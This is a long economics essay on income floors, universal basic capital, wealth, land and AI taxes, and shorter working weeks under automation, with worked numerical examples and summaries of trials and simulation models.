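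A tax-funded floor does not add to the country's total income. It shifts spending power from richer to poorer people, so rents would rise in cheap districts and fall in expensive ones. Recipients could also move to cheaper towns, since the payment does not depend on having a local job. A land value tax would recover part of landlords' gains.

Evidence on how much of a universal income would be lost to higher rents and prices is mostly indirect. Gabrielle Fack found in 2006 that French landlords captured 78 cents of each extra euro of housing benefit, but tenants can spend that benefit only on rent, which makes it easier for landlords to capture than cash. In Kenya, Dennis Egger and colleagues studied cash grants of about 1,000 dollars to more than 10,000 poor households and found that local prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent. Workers and shops in those villages had time to spare, so the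 result may not apply to a city with a housing shortage.

Wages could move in either direction. A subsidy that goes only to people with jobs draws more people into work, which lets employers pay less. A UBI goes to everyone, so people can more easily refuse unpleasant jobs, and employers may have to pay more to fill them. But it also makes it easier to accept a pleasant job that pays badly. In the German trial, recipients said they would need 2,424 euros a month to accept a new job, and the comparison group said 2,497, a difference that could easily be chance. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that the benefit went to recipients, not their employers. They caution that paying a whole country could have other effects, which payments to 107 people can't show.

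In the model of Daruich and Fernández, wages fall by about 4 per cent because people have less equipment to work with. Under full automation, wages would already be held down to the cost of a machine, so employers could capture little of the income floor by cutting them, but landlords could still capture some of it by raising rents.

### Keeping the floor from sinking

The rule for raising the payment each year can matter more than its starting level. Suppose average income is 48,000 and the floor is 12,000. Suppose also that over the next 20 years prices rise by 2 per cent a year, real incomes grow by 8 per cent a year, and the capital share rises from 40 to 80 per cent.

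| Rule for raising the floor | What it buys after 20 years, in today's money | Share of average income |
|---|---|---|
| Never raise it | 8,100 | 4% |
| Raise it with prices | 12,000 | 5% |
| Raise it with average income | 55,900 | 25% |
| Raise it with capital income per person | 111,900 | 50% |

Iran shows what can happen without such a rule. At the end of 2010 it began paying almost every citizen 455,000 rials a month, then worth about 45 dollars, to make up for higher fuel prices. The government left the amount unchanged for more than a decade, and inflation destroyed most of its value.

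Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than their profits. They would have a lot to gain, since in this example raising the floor only with prices would, after two decades, save taxpayers almost 20 per cent of national income each year. Under UBC, the payment grows automatically with capital income, and a government could cut it only by openly taking something from every citizen.

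One weakness of UBC is that people may sell their holdings. Russia gave nearly all its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to investors who went on to control large companies. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate their UBC holdings. Governments would also have to stop people from borrowing against them, because a lender could otherwise take the income for years. A UBI would need the same restriction on borrowing. Trammell and Ho note that American law already bars people from borrowing against their social security.

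### Cash or capital

A public fund or UBC has to be very large to provide a floor. If it pays out 4 per cent of its assets a year, it needs 300,000 dollars per person to give everyone 12,000 dollars a year. For 340 million Americans that is 102 trillion dollars, about twice the value Altman put on all American companies in 2021. A fund could reach that size only after a long period of growth, and until then taxes would have to pay for most of the floor.

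The first national UBI, in the Pacific country of the Marshall Islands, comes from a small trust fund that the United States set up under a treaty. The Lowy Institute points out that relying on this fund leaves the scheme exposed to foreign decisions and financial markets. On 26 November 2025 the country paid each citizen who had signed up 201.92 dollars, the first quarterly payment (Johnson, in *Marshall Islands abuzz over ‘UBI’*). RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* puts the cost at about 30 million dollars a year for 40,000 people.

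Trammell and Ho rank schemes by how much control citizens have over capital. They place private charity, where recipients rely entirely on the owners' goodwill, below UBI, public funds and UBC. They place a deliberately extreme idea above all three. Each citizen would own equipment with a switch that can shut it down, which would give people without jobs a power like the one workers have today to stop production by striking.

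People who wanted to own capital could buy shares with a UBI, so the government needs a reason to make that choice for them. Trammell and Ho suggest that people used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone, because a few people who controlled most of the machines could dominate politics. A large fund can also buy into private companies that small investors cannot invest in, and can vote its shares more easily than millions of individuals. The political argument is the strongest because it holds even if everyone invests sensibly.

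Ownership does not remove the need for taxes. If companies give shares to a UBC scheme, existing shareholders lose just as they would from a one-time wealth tax, and they have the same reasons to move abroad. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal by Mark Garman that would base each company's contribution on its domestic sales, so that moving its headquarters would not reduce it.

### Would people stop working and studying?

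Bastani and Waldenström object that a UBI would weaken the incentive to work and study among large parts of the population, with serious effects on long-run productivity. The trials support a mild version of the claim about work, but the evidence about education is mixed. In the American trial, Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on the number of degrees completed. About 3 per cent more of the German recipients were in training or education, but this difference may be due to chance. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* that parents in the American trial spent more on their children and supervised them more closely.

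Long-run models predict worse results because they include the taxes that fund the payments. *Cash Transfer Policies in Developing Countries* (Ferreira, Peruffo and Valério, 2025) compares a UBI in Brazil with a payment to poor families whose children attend school. In the model, the UBI eventually lowers savings and education and raises poverty, while the conditional payment reduces poverty. A majority of today's voters would still choose the UBI, because the losses fall on later generations.

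How much output falls when people work less depends on labour's share of income. If people cut their hours by a fifth, output falls by roughly a fifth of that share, which is 12 per cent of output when labour receives 60 per cent of income but 1 per cent when it receives 5. Under full automation, the wage a child could expect from studying would also be close to nothing, with or without a floor. People would still have other reasons to learn, such as curiosity or judging what their government and its machines were doing, and a UBI would not weaken those. Bastani and Waldenström accept that some form of UBI may be the only sensible policy once the economy needs little human labour, though they think that is a long way off.

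The danger is that governments set policy for full automation and only partial automation arrives. A child who starts school this year will not look for work for more than a decade. If a generous floor and the taxes that fund it discouraged study, the economy could lack skilled workers just when the tasks machines could not do were limiting output.

Tying the floor to capital income would reduce this risk. A floor worth a quarter of capital income per person would equal 10 per cent of average income at a capital share of 40 per cent, and 20 per cent at a capital share of 80 per cent. The floor would rise as income shifted from wages to capital, so nobody would have to predict when that shift would happen.

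### Would a floor make people dependent?

*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that recipients in the German trial had better mental health, felt more in control of their lives, and saved and gave away more. This is the opposite of what some critics fear, which is that people who live on payments lose confidence and purpose. In the United States the gains in well-being faded after a year, but *New Research*, a page by the trial's co-author Sarah Miller, reports some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important. Most people in both trials kept their jobs, so neither trial shows how people would feel if the payment were their whole income and they had no job to return to.

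The political version of the objection is harder to answer. It holds that people with no labour to withhold could not defend their payments. Democracy and the welfare state developed after the Industrial Revolution, when owners needed literate workers, and those workers could organise and strike. Trammell and Ho reply that rich people already pay tax partly because each expects the law to punish anyone who refuses, and that this arrangement could survive even if workers were no longer needed. They concede that a sudden shock might break it.

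Without an income floor, people who own no capital in a fully automated economy would still depend on others, whether relatives or charities, whose support is less predictable than a payment fixed in law. Universal basic capital (UBC) would give them a stronger claim than a payment would, but a share is also only a legal right. Anyone who controlled the machines, the courts and the police could ignore the shares as easily as stop the payments.

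## A whole package worked through with numbers

An income floor, the taxes that fund it and a shorter working week all affect one another, and arithmetic on a small invented economy can show how. The figures are illustrative. National income is 100. In today's economy the labour share is 60 per cent, and in the automated economy it is 10 per cent. Three groups divide wages and capital income in the same proportions in both:

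| | Bottom half | Middle 40% | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all wages | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Share of all capital income | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Income in today's economy | 15 + 2 = 17 | 30 + 10 = 40 | 15 + 28 = 43 |
| Income in the automated economy | 2.5 + 4.5 = 7 | 5 + 22.5 = 27.5 | 2.5 + 63 = 65.5 |

The capital shares match Piketty's figures for the United States in 2010, which Zucman tabulates in *Income inequality across time and space*. The wage shares are more approximate. The top tenth of earners received 25 per cent of wages in Europe that year and 35 per cent in the United States. With the American figure, the top group would start at 49 in today's economy and 66.5 in the automated one, so the choice of wage share matters much less once wages are small.

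Milanovic (2017), in *Increasing Capital Income Share and Its Effect on Personal Income Inequality*, explains that a larger capital share increases inequality only if capital income is concentrated and the people who receive it are also rich overall. Unemployment benefits are even more concentrated than capital income, since most people receive none, but they reduce inequality because they go to poor people. In this example, the same people are at the top for both wages and capital, and each percentage point of income that moves from wages to capital raises the Gini coefficient by 0.004, so automation raises it from 0.46 to 0.66.

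### A 30 per cent tax, with and without avoidance

Suppose the government taxes all income at 30 per cent and divides the revenue equally among everyone, so the bottom half of the population receives half of it. The lower part of the table repeats the calculation with half of all capital income escaping the tax. Figures in this and later tables are rounded.

| | Bottom half, today | Middle 40%, today | Top tenth, today | Bottom half, automated | Middle 40%, automated | Top tenth, automated |
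|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income before tax | 17 | 40 | 43 | 7 | 27.5 | 65.5 |
| Tax if everyone pays | −5.1 | −12 | −12.9 | −2.1 | −8.3 | −19.7 |
| Equal payment | +15 | +12 | +3 | +15 | +12 | +3 |
| **Income afterwards** | 26.9 | 40 | 33.1 | 19.9 | 31.3 | 48.9 |
| Tax if half of capital income escapes | −4.8 | −10.5 | −8.7 | −1.4 | −4.9 | −10.2 |
| Equal payment | +12 | +9.6 | +2.4 | +8.3 | +6.6 | +1.7 |
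| **Income afterwards** | 24.2 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 13.8 | 29.2 | 57.0 |

If everyone pays, the Gini falls by 30 per cent, as it does with any flat tax paid out equally. That brings the automated economy's Gini down to 0.47, about the same as today's economy before any tax.

Avoidance adds 3.6 points to the top group's share in today's economy and 8.1 points in the automated one. The payment to each person also falls, by 20 per cent today and 45 per cent in the automated economy.

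How the government spends the revenue matters as much as whether it raises any. If it used the 30 to subsidise wages in proportion to what people already earn, the top group's share would be 37.6 today and 53.4 in the automated economy. If it subsidised AI and the benefit went to owners of capital, that share would rise to 51.1 and 66.9, higher than with no policy. Growiec and colleagues reach the same ranking in their model.

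They also expect universal basic capital to work better than a capital tax if owners can hide income or move it abroad. Giving everyone an equal stake in 30 per cent of all capital would leave the top group with 35.8 today and 49.3 in the automated economy. That is close to the result of a 30 per cent tax that nobody avoids, and much lower than the 57.0 that remains when people avoid the tax. However, owners could also try to avoid handing over the shares.

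### A higher top rate and a land tax

Now suppose that, instead of the 30 per cent tax, the government charges 40 per cent on the half of the top group's income above some threshold. This rate would later be added to the general tax. Separately, suppose it introduces a land tax that raises 6, roughly what all private land in the United States might earn in a year. It pays out the proceeds of each tax equally.

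| | Bottom half, today | Middle 40%, today | Top tenth, today | Bottom half, automated | Middle 40%, automated | Top tenth, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra top tax | 0 | 0 | −8.6 | 0 | 0 | −13.1 |
| Equal payment | +4.3 | +3.4 | +0.9 | +6.6 | +5.2 | +1.3 |
| **Income with the top tax only** | 21.3 | 43.4 | 35.3 | 13.6 | 32.7 | 53.7 |
| Land tax | −0.3 | −1.5 | −4.2 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −4.2 |
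| Equal payment | +3 | +2.4 | +0.6 | +3 | +2.4 | +0.6 |
| **Income with the land tax only** | 19.7 | 40.9 | 39.4 | 9.7 | 28.4 | 61.9 |

The top tax would reduce the top group's share more in the automated economy if the threshold stayed at the same amount of money. About two-thirds of the group's income would then be above the threshold, and its share would fall to 49.7 instead of 53.7.

The land tax takes 3.6 from the top group in both economies because the example assumes that people own land in the same proportions as other capital, and that land rent stays at 6 per cent of income. If people owned land in the same proportions as Americans own homes, the top group would lose only 2.0. If automation made land so scarce that rent rose to 34 per cent of income, a tax that took all the rent would cut the top group's share from 65.5 to 45.1.

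### A fifth fewer hours

Suppose everyone works a fifth fewer hours for the same weekly pay, and employers hire enough people to make up the lost hours. Output does not change, but the wage bill rises by a quarter, and the increase comes out of capital income.

| | Bottom half, today | Middle 40%, today | Top tenth, today | Bottom half, automated | Middle 40%, automated | Top tenth, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
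| Wages | 18.8 | 37.5 | 18.8 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Capital income | 1.3 | 6.3 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 21.9 | 61.3 |
| **Income afterwards** | 20 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 7.5 | 28.1 | 64.4 |

The shorter week lowers the top group's share by 6.8 points today and by 1.1 points in the automated economy. In today's economy, the new workers receive all of the extra 15 in wages, and the table assumes that a quarter of it goes to people in the top tenth. If all the new workers came from the bottom half, the top group would have 32.5. The EU simulation *Labour supply and welfare effects of the four-day work week scenarios* supports a result between the two, since it finds that the number of people in work rises most among lower-income households.

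The outcome is very different if hourly pay stays the same and nobody is hired. Wages in today's economy fall from 60 to 48 while capital income stays at 40, so the top group's share rises to 40 out of 88, or 45.5 per cent, although its members are poorer too. This assumes that owners earn as much as before with fewer people running their machines. If profits fell in proportion to wages, the shares would not change and everyone would have less money.

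### The measures together

In the full package, the government shortens the working week at full pay, taxes land, and charges 30 per cent on all other income, plus a further 40 percentage points on half of the top group's other income. Landowners pay no income tax on their rent because the land tax takes all of it.

| | Bottom half, today | Middle 40%, today | Top tenth, today | Bottom half, automated | Middle 40%, automated | Top tenth, automated |
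|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income after the hours cut | 20 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 7.5 | 28.1 | 64.4 |
| Land tax | −0.3 | −1.5 | −4.2 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −4.2 |
| 30% income tax | −5.9 | −12.7 | −9.6 | −2.2 | −8.0 | −18.1 |
| Extra top tax | 0 | 0 | −6.4 | 0 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Equal payment | +20.3 | +16.2 | +4.1 | +23.1 | +18.5 | +4.6 |
| **Income afterwards** | 34.1 | 45.8 | 20.1 | 28.2 | 37.1 | 34.7 |
| **If half of other capital income escapes** | 32.1 | 44.9 | 23.0 | 19.8 | 33.0 | 47.2 |

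With the package, the bottom half would have more in the automated economy than the 17 they have today, even if owners hid half their income and automation added nothing to output. Without it, output would have to grow 2.4-fold for them to keep 17. The middle group would need output to grow under the package to keep the 40 it has today, by 8 per cent if everyone paid their taxes and by 21 per cent if half of capital income escaped tax.

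### Why the effects cannot be added

The separate effects of the four measures add up to a cut of 28.0 points in the top group's share in today's economy, to 15.0, but the package cuts it by only 22.9. The hours cut shows why most clearly. On its own, it takes 6.75 from the top group. With the income taxes in place, the government already takes about half of that money, so the top group loses only about half as much.

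The two income taxes add up exactly if the government introduces only these two, because it charges both on the same pretax income. The overlap comes from measures that change the income that another tax is charged on.

Enami, Lustig and Aranda, in *Analytic Foundations*, recommend judging each instrument by its marginal contribution, meaning how much more inequality there would be if the government dropped that instrument and kept the rest. In this package, the top group's share would rise by the following numbers of points:

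| Measure | Alone, today | Within the package, today | Alone, automated | Within the package, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours cut at full pay | 6.8 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Land tax | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 30% income tax | 9.9 | 6.8 | 16.7 | 15.2 |
| Extra top tax | 7.7 | 5.8 | 11.8 | 10.8 |

The "alone" columns give the fall in the share when the government uses only that measure.

A tax that raises inequality on its own can reduce it when combined with payments. Lustig and Enami (2016) reproduce an example by Peter Lambert in which four people have incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and pay taxes of 6, 9, 12 and 15. The poorest person loses 60 per cent of their income and the richest 37.5 per cent, so the tax alone raises the Gini from 0.25 to 0.30. But if the government also pays the four people 21, 14, 7 and 0 respectively, everyone ends up with 25. The payments alone would lower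 the Gini to 0.05, and adding the tax lowers it to 0.

This matters for a floor funded by a tax on spending, which looks unfair by itself because poor people spend a larger share of their income. In *How Accurate Is the Kakwani Index*, Enami, Larroulet and Lustig examined taxes and benefits in 39 countries and found that such reversals are rare, except for indirect taxes such as sales taxes. In about a quarter of the countries, indirect taxes were regressive and still reduced inequality.

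### When tax and benefit withdrawal fall on the same pay

The package pays everyone the same amount, so a low earner keeps 70 of every extra 100. A government might instead reduce the payment as people earn more. If it withdraws 50 per cent of after-tax income, someone who earns an extra 100 pays 30 in tax and then loses half of the remaining 70. They keep 35, which is a marginal rate of 65 per cent:

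1 − (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.65

Britain's main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, is calculated this way, on earnings after tax (Turn2us, *Universal Credit income*). In the 2024/25 tax year, income tax and National Insurance took 28p of each extra pound earned and the benefit fell by 55 per cent of the other 72p, so the worker lost 68p in total (Lewis, 2024).

Each additional scheme with its own withdrawal rule makes this worse. If a separate housing payment also fell by 20 per cent of after-tax income, the person in the example would keep 21 instead of 35. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (2024) found that 6 per cent of British workers would face marginal rates above 75 per cent, and that merging help with council tax into Universal Credit would leave almost no one above that rate. Sudden cut-offs are worse still. According to Economics Observatory's *Why do some people in the UK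 face marginal tax rates*, some parents can lose tens of thousands of pounds of support by earning one pound more.

Governments accept these high rates because withdrawing the payment as income rises allows a lower tax. If everyone in a group has the group's average income and the government guarantees 30 per cent of the national average, paying everyone the same amount requires a 30 per cent tax. With 50 per cent withdrawal, a tax of about 7 per cent is enough in today's economy, though the bottom half then face a marginal rate of 54 per cent. The automated economy would need a tax of about 12 per cent, because far more people would receive nearly the full amount.

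### Shorter hours and tax revenue

Withdrawal also shifts part of the cost of shorter hours to the government. Suppose someone goes from 40 hours to 32 at the same hourly pay, so their weekly wage falls from 1,000 to 800. With a 30 per cent tax and 50 per cent withdrawal, they lose 70. The government collects 60 less in tax and pays 70 more in benefits.

A shorter week can shrink or expand the wage-tax base. A 30 per cent tax that half of capital income escapes raises 24 in today's economy. A shorter week cuts this to 20.4 if hourly pay stays the same and employers hire nobody, so the floor falls by 15 per cent. It increases revenue to 26.3 if weekly pay stays the same and employers replace the lost hours, because income moves from profits, which owners can hide, to wages, which employers report. In the automated economy, neither version changes revenue by more than 0.6.

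Two organisations that favour shorter hours describe the same pattern. *Time banking*, by the British think tank IPPR, calculates that cutting full-time hours by 20 per cent and lengthening part-time jobs would remove about 16 per cent of all hours, along with the corresponding pay and tax receipts. Raising the minimum wage by about a fifth would make the change roughly neutral for the public finances. The Austrian trade union federation ÖGB (2024) finds that revenue from wage taxes and social insurance rises if workers receive full pay and nothing else changes.

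*The economic impact of a reduction in working hours in Austria*, by Strohner and Berger, models a cut from 40 hours to 32. It finds that employment falls if workers keep full pay, the opposite of what the package assumes, and rises moderately only if they accept less. EcoAustria's *The economic impact of reduced working hours in Austria* puts the loss of output with full pay at about 7 per cent. If output in today's economy fell from 100 to 93, nobody was hired and total wages stayed at 60, the top group's share would still fall, from 43 to 41 per cent. Incomes would be more equal, but the bottom half would be slightly poorer, with 16.7 instead of 17.

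### Recovering a floor that leaks into rents

Part of the income floor may go to landlords. In today's economy, the 30 per cent tax and equal payment leave the bottom half 9.9 better off. Suppose they all rent, the number of homes is fixed and 30 per cent of their gain goes on higher rents. Landlords then receive an extra 3.0. If the top group owns the same share of rented homes as of other capital, it gets 2.1 of this, and its income rises from 33.1 to 35.2.

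The buildings cost no more to run than before, so the increase is all land rent and a land tax can collect it. If the tax takes 85 per cent of the rent, the government recovers 2.5. Once it has paid this out equally, the top group is back to 33.7. Higher rents cost the bottom half 2.8 after counting the little land they own, but they get back only 1.1, because half of the payout goes to everyone else. The government would have to direct the money towards tenants to compensate them fully. It would also have to revalue land often, since a tax on old values would miss the increase.

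The size of the leak is uncertain. *The incidence of housing allowances* notes that newer studies of housing benefits found smaller effects on rents than older ones such as Gabrielle Fack's French study. When Britain cut housing benefit for about a million households, Brewer, Browne and colleagues found that tenants bore about 90 per cent of the loss in the short run, which suggests that little of the benefit had been going to landlords. With a 10 per cent leak, the top group's income in the example would rise only to 33.8. However, rents may adjust over a longer period than the British study covered.

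A land tax could also pay for part of the floor. The Schalkenbach Foundation, which campaigns for land taxes, estimates in *Universal Land Dividend* that land rents in the Denver area could fund $275 a month for each resident if the government collected all of the rent.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

- **Changes in output.** Apart from the variations on the hours cut, national income stays at 100 however high the taxes are. In one scenario in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), a tax high enough to stop automation protects the pay of exposed workers but cuts total consumption by 15 per cent and the stock of capital by 39 per cent. The package leaves the bottom half of today's economy with twice their original income, so output would have to halve before they lost from it. The middle group would lose after a fall of about 13 per cent.
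- **Public services and existing taxes.** The government pays out everything it collects. American taxes already take about 25 per cent of output, and the package would raise another 41 per cent in today's economy and 46 per cent in the automated one. Total taxes would therefore be about two-thirds of income or more.
- **Differences within groups.** The bottom half includes pensioners who own their homes and young people in debt, and the top tenth includes both surgeons and the founders of AI companies. A package can help a group on average and still leave some of its members worse off.
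- **Changes in ownership.** Capital stays divided 5/25/70. If people owned machines as unequally as Americans own company shares, the top tenth would have about 81 per cent of income in the automated economy before any policy. Heavy taxes would also gradually change who owns what.
- **Foreign owners.** All the income stays in the country. Wossnig assumes that foreign owners of AI collect about an eighth of output in licence fees. If an eighth of income left the automated economy this way, a 30 per cent tax would raise 26.3 instead of 30. The top group's share of what remained would fall slightly, to 64.9 per cent, although every group would be poorer.
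- **Free time.** The tables count only money.

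## What simulation models of these packages have found

Economists use simulation models to estimate how a package would affect wages, investment and ownership, and whether it would shrink the economy that pays for it. Calculations that hold national income fixed cannot show such a loss. The models' results conflict, sometimes even on whether a policy helps. Many of these conflicts come from different assumptions about automation that nobody can yet check.

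### Four kinds of model

**Microsimulation** applies tax and benefit rules to a representative sample of thousands of real households. For each one, such as a couple with two children and one salary, a researcher computes disposable income under the current rules and under the new ones. The method captures details that other models lose, such as a benefit that stops when someone earns one pound over the limit. But in its basic form, nobody changes jobs, and wages and rents stay the same. The sample also consists of today's households, so to study a heavily automated economy, the researcher must first decide which of them lose their wages and who receives the extra capital income. Those decisions could affect the results more than the tax rules do.

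Formulas built on measured elasticities calculate an answer from a few observable numbers. Diamond and Saez calculate a top tax rate of 73 per cent using only the spread of top incomes and how those incomes respond to tax. Anyone can check these inputs. But such formulas are most reliable for small changes, under conditions close to those in which researchers measured the response, and nobody has measured it in an economy without wages.

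**General-equilibrium models with unequal households** calculate wages, interest rates and output along with people's choices. The simulated households differ in skills, savings and luck, and a computer calculates how much each would work and save at a given wage and interest rate. If households save more than firms want to invest, the computer lowers the interest rate and recalculates until the two match. Daruich and Fernández used such a model to estimate the long-run damage from taxes that fund a UBI. Most of these models assume that people plan sensibly and that anyone willing to work at the going wage finds a job, so they are a poor guide to mass unemployment.

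**Agent-based and stock-flow models** include less of that planning. In an agent-based model, each simulated person follows a rule, such as spending 85 per cent of their wages, and the economy's behaviour results from their combined actions. A stock-flow model keeps complete accounts, so every payment is somebody's income and every debt is somebody's asset. These models handle public debt, unemployment and the slow growth of fortunes well. Their weakness is that people in them follow set rules, while a real owner facing a new 5 per cent wealth tax would look for new ways to avoid it.

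### France with faster automation

EUROGREEN, the model of France that D'Alessandro and colleagues use, combines complete accounts with data on what each industry buys from the others. Output depends on how much people and governments spend. New technologies arrive partly at random, so the results for each scenario are medians of 500 runs. D'Alessandro and colleagues represent extra automation by making technologies that save a lot of labour more likely from 2023. If the government does nothing, unemployment in 2050 is 1.5 percentage points higher than without the extra automation, and the labour share is 2.3 points lower, at 61.7 per cent. The Gini coefficient for income is 0.352.

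They then test three responses. The first is a basic income that pays working-age adults 5,580 euros a year and replaces part of their other benefits. The second is a job guarantee, under which the government hires up to 300,000 unemployed people a year at the minimum wage. The third cuts the working week from 35 hours to 30 over five years without cutting pay. A wealth tax of up to 5 per cent a year helps to fund the first two.

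| Policy | Gini in 2050 | Unemployment | Government deficit, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income and wealth tax | 0.313 | 11.6% | About 6 |
| Job guarantee and wealth tax | 0.290 | 5.6% | About 6 |
| Shorter hours | 0.325 | 9.6% | Lower than with no policy |
| Basic income, job guarantee and wealth tax | 0.275 to 0.285 | 2.8% to 5.0% | 11 |
| Job guarantee, shorter hours and wealth tax | 0.275 to 0.285 | 2.8% to 5.0% | 2.3 to 3.7 |
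| Basic income, shorter hours and wealth tax | 0.275 to 0.285 | 4.5 points lower than with no policy | 2.3 to 3.7 |
| All of them | 0.259 | 2.8% to 5.0% | 7.3 |

The effects overlap, as they did in the invented economy. The three responses' separate cuts to the Gini add up to 0.128, but together the responses cut it by only 0.093.

The comparison favours the basic income and the job guarantee, because only they come with a wealth tax. The tax reaches its 5 per cent limit in 2027 with the basic income and in 2047 with the job guarantee. D'Alessandro and colleagues never run the tax alone, so it is unclear how much of the fall in inequality it causes. The basic income is worth 465 euros a month, almost the same as the 456 euros that the OECD calculated France could afford by scrapping existing benefits, a change that would have raised poverty. The basic income probably does better in EUROGREEN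 because the wealth tax and a larger deficit provide new money.

Shorter hours look good in the model because employers pay for them. Wages rise, workers spend more, and the government collects more tax without any new spending. This conflicts with evidence from France's move to a 35-hour week. Carry, Montialoux and colleagues estimated that the change would have reduced employment at the affected firms by 4 per cent without the payroll tax cuts. But they compared firms with one another, so they would have missed the effect of any extra spending that helped all firms equally. The true effect on jobs could therefore be better than their estimate, though nobody has shown that it was positive.

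The automation in this model is also mild. Wages still make up most of national income in 2050, so the results apply better to the next two decades than to a heavily automated economy.

### Wealth taxes and foreign owners

Wossnig simulates 2,000 households through near-complete automation and measures wealth, not income. Wealth inequality grows because some households earn persistently higher returns than others. Without taxes, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. A 2 per cent annual wealth tax lowers it to 0.15, and a 1 per cent tax to 0.19. An income tax that funds a UBI lowers it only to 0.58.

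Several features of the model help to produce this gap. A 2 per cent annual tax removes 87 per cent of a fortune over a century if the fortune would otherwise only have kept pace with the economy. Wossnig reports the outcome after 600 periods, which appear to be years, judging by the interest and depreciation rates. The government also takes part of the tax in shares, at book value, so no owner has to sell at a loss. It ends up with assets worth five to seven years of output, while the economy's whole capital stock is worth eight to ten. Households are more equal partly because the government owns much of what the rich would have owned.

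A UBI also looks weaker when judged by its effect on wealth. People spend most of a cash payment, so it raises their living standards but adds little to their savings. It would still make disposable incomes more equal. The simulation gives good reason to prefer a wealth tax for breaking up concentrated ownership, but it does not show that a UBI fails to help people without wages.

Wossnig assumes, based on Scandinavian research by Jakobsen and colleagues, that owners avoid a wealth tax by moving 2 per cent of household shareholdings abroad for each percentage point of tax. At a 5 per cent rate, 7.6 per cent of household wealth is abroad, and counting it changes the Gini by only about 0.01. Norway's experience after 2022 suggests that owners' response to a wealth tax could be much larger.

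Wossnig also ran the model about 1,150 times with different assumptions to see which ones mattered. The spread of returns between households played a part in about 61 per cent of the variation in the wealth Gini. The assumptions about avoidance and emigration accounted for 5 or 6 per cent each, although a second run put them closer to 13. The Gini without taxes is 0.44 if a household's return typically differs from the average by 3 percentage points instead of 5, and 0.75 if it differs by 7. So an assumption about investment returns can change the Gini as much as many policies do.

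The best policy also depends on where the owners of AI live. In a second version of the model, AI companies charge customers well above their costs, and this rent takes about 13 per cent of national output. If the owners live in the country, its wealth Gini is about 0.60, and a 5 per cent wealth tax brings it down to about 0.54. If they live abroad, the Gini is already 0.54 without any tax, because the country's statistics leave them out. But they use the rent to buy the country's companies until they own 69 per cent of its capital, and a wealth tax on residents cannot touch them. Taxes collected where customers use the AI work better:

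| Tax in a country that imports AI | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of capital | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69% | 0.544 |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% | 0.540 |
| 10% on the value of AI services | 3.7 | 51% | 0.535 |
| 30% of fees sent abroad, paid to residents | 4.0 | 40% | 0.506 |

In the model, any firm can buy more robots, so competition keeps their return low and the robot tax raises little revenue.

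The 69 per cent figure is based on the assumption that foreign owners can spend their rent only on the country's own assets. If they take all of it home as goods instead, their share of the capital falls to zero, but the country's output is 25 to 30 per cent lower. The revenue figures depend on the AI company continuing to report its fees where the customers are. When Wossnig applies all these taxes together and lets the company book more of its fees in low-tax countries, revenue falls from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output. Competition would push the price of AI down towards its cost and so protect the country's ownership without a tax, but there would then be no rent to tax. The size of the rent is also an assumption, and Wossnig expects it to rise if a few companies gain more power over prices.

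### Growiec and colleagues' ranking

Growiec and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about taxing AI services. They rank policies by how much each reduces the long-run variance of income, after dividing income by its average. UBC ranks first because it equalises both ownership and income, while capital taxes that fund a UBI equalise only income. Selling permits to build compute and robots works like a capital tax but is harder to evade, because companies have to pay before they build. Taxes on land, energy and consumption have weaker effects, and a token tax has no lasting effect.

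The token tax fails in Growiec and colleagues' model because income eventually moves from software, which companies can copy freely, to the owners of chips and robots. Wossnig instead assumes that anyone can build more hardware but only a few companies own a leading AI model. The value of a tax on AI services therefore depends on whether those companies can keep charging far more than their costs. If cheap rivals catch up with them, Growiec and colleagues are right that the tax fails. Wossnig points out that Chinese companies already give away strong models, which pushes prices down.

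Growiec and colleagues also write that a UBI without a tax leaves inequality unchanged, which the earlier example of three people showed to be untrue of their own measure. If the average income is m and everyone receives an extra b, that measure becomes:

new variance = old variance × (m ÷ (m + b))²

where both variances use income divided by its average. If b is a quarter of m, this measure falls by 36 per cent. Their ranking survives the correction, because each tax in it comes with a UBI and the extra money has to come from somewhere. But the correction matters to a country that receives money from abroad. If foreign AI companies paid it a share of their profits, the government could reduce inequality simply by dividing the money equally, without taxing any of its own residents.

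Growiec and colleagues infer that taxes on land and energy, which their model leaves out, would eventually work like a capital tax, since machines need both.

### When workers choose the taxes

The policy that is best for workers may also increase inequality. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, compared with leaving tax rates alone, the taxes that workers would vote for bring them a gain of 0.7 per cent and owners of capital a gain of 21.6 per cent.

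An earlier draft, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2023), *Growth, Income Distribution and Policy Implications of Automation*, explains why. Workers vote for lower capital taxes at first, so that owners build machines faster and wages rise sooner. In the meantime workers accept smaller transfers to fund the tax cut, which nearly cancels their gain from earlier wage growth. Owners receive the tax cut without giving up anything. In the long run the tax on capital income is only slightly higher than today, at 37.7 instead of 36 per cent, while the tax on wages falls from 23 to 11 per cent.

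Workers and owners also both gain from automation itself. In the draft, automation that doubles output is worth 24.6 per cent more consumption to workers and 57.7 per cent more to owners under today's tax rates. Under the rates that workers choose, the figures are 26.1 and 84.5 per cent. Judging policies only by inequality would mean rejecting the rates that workers in the model choose for themselves.

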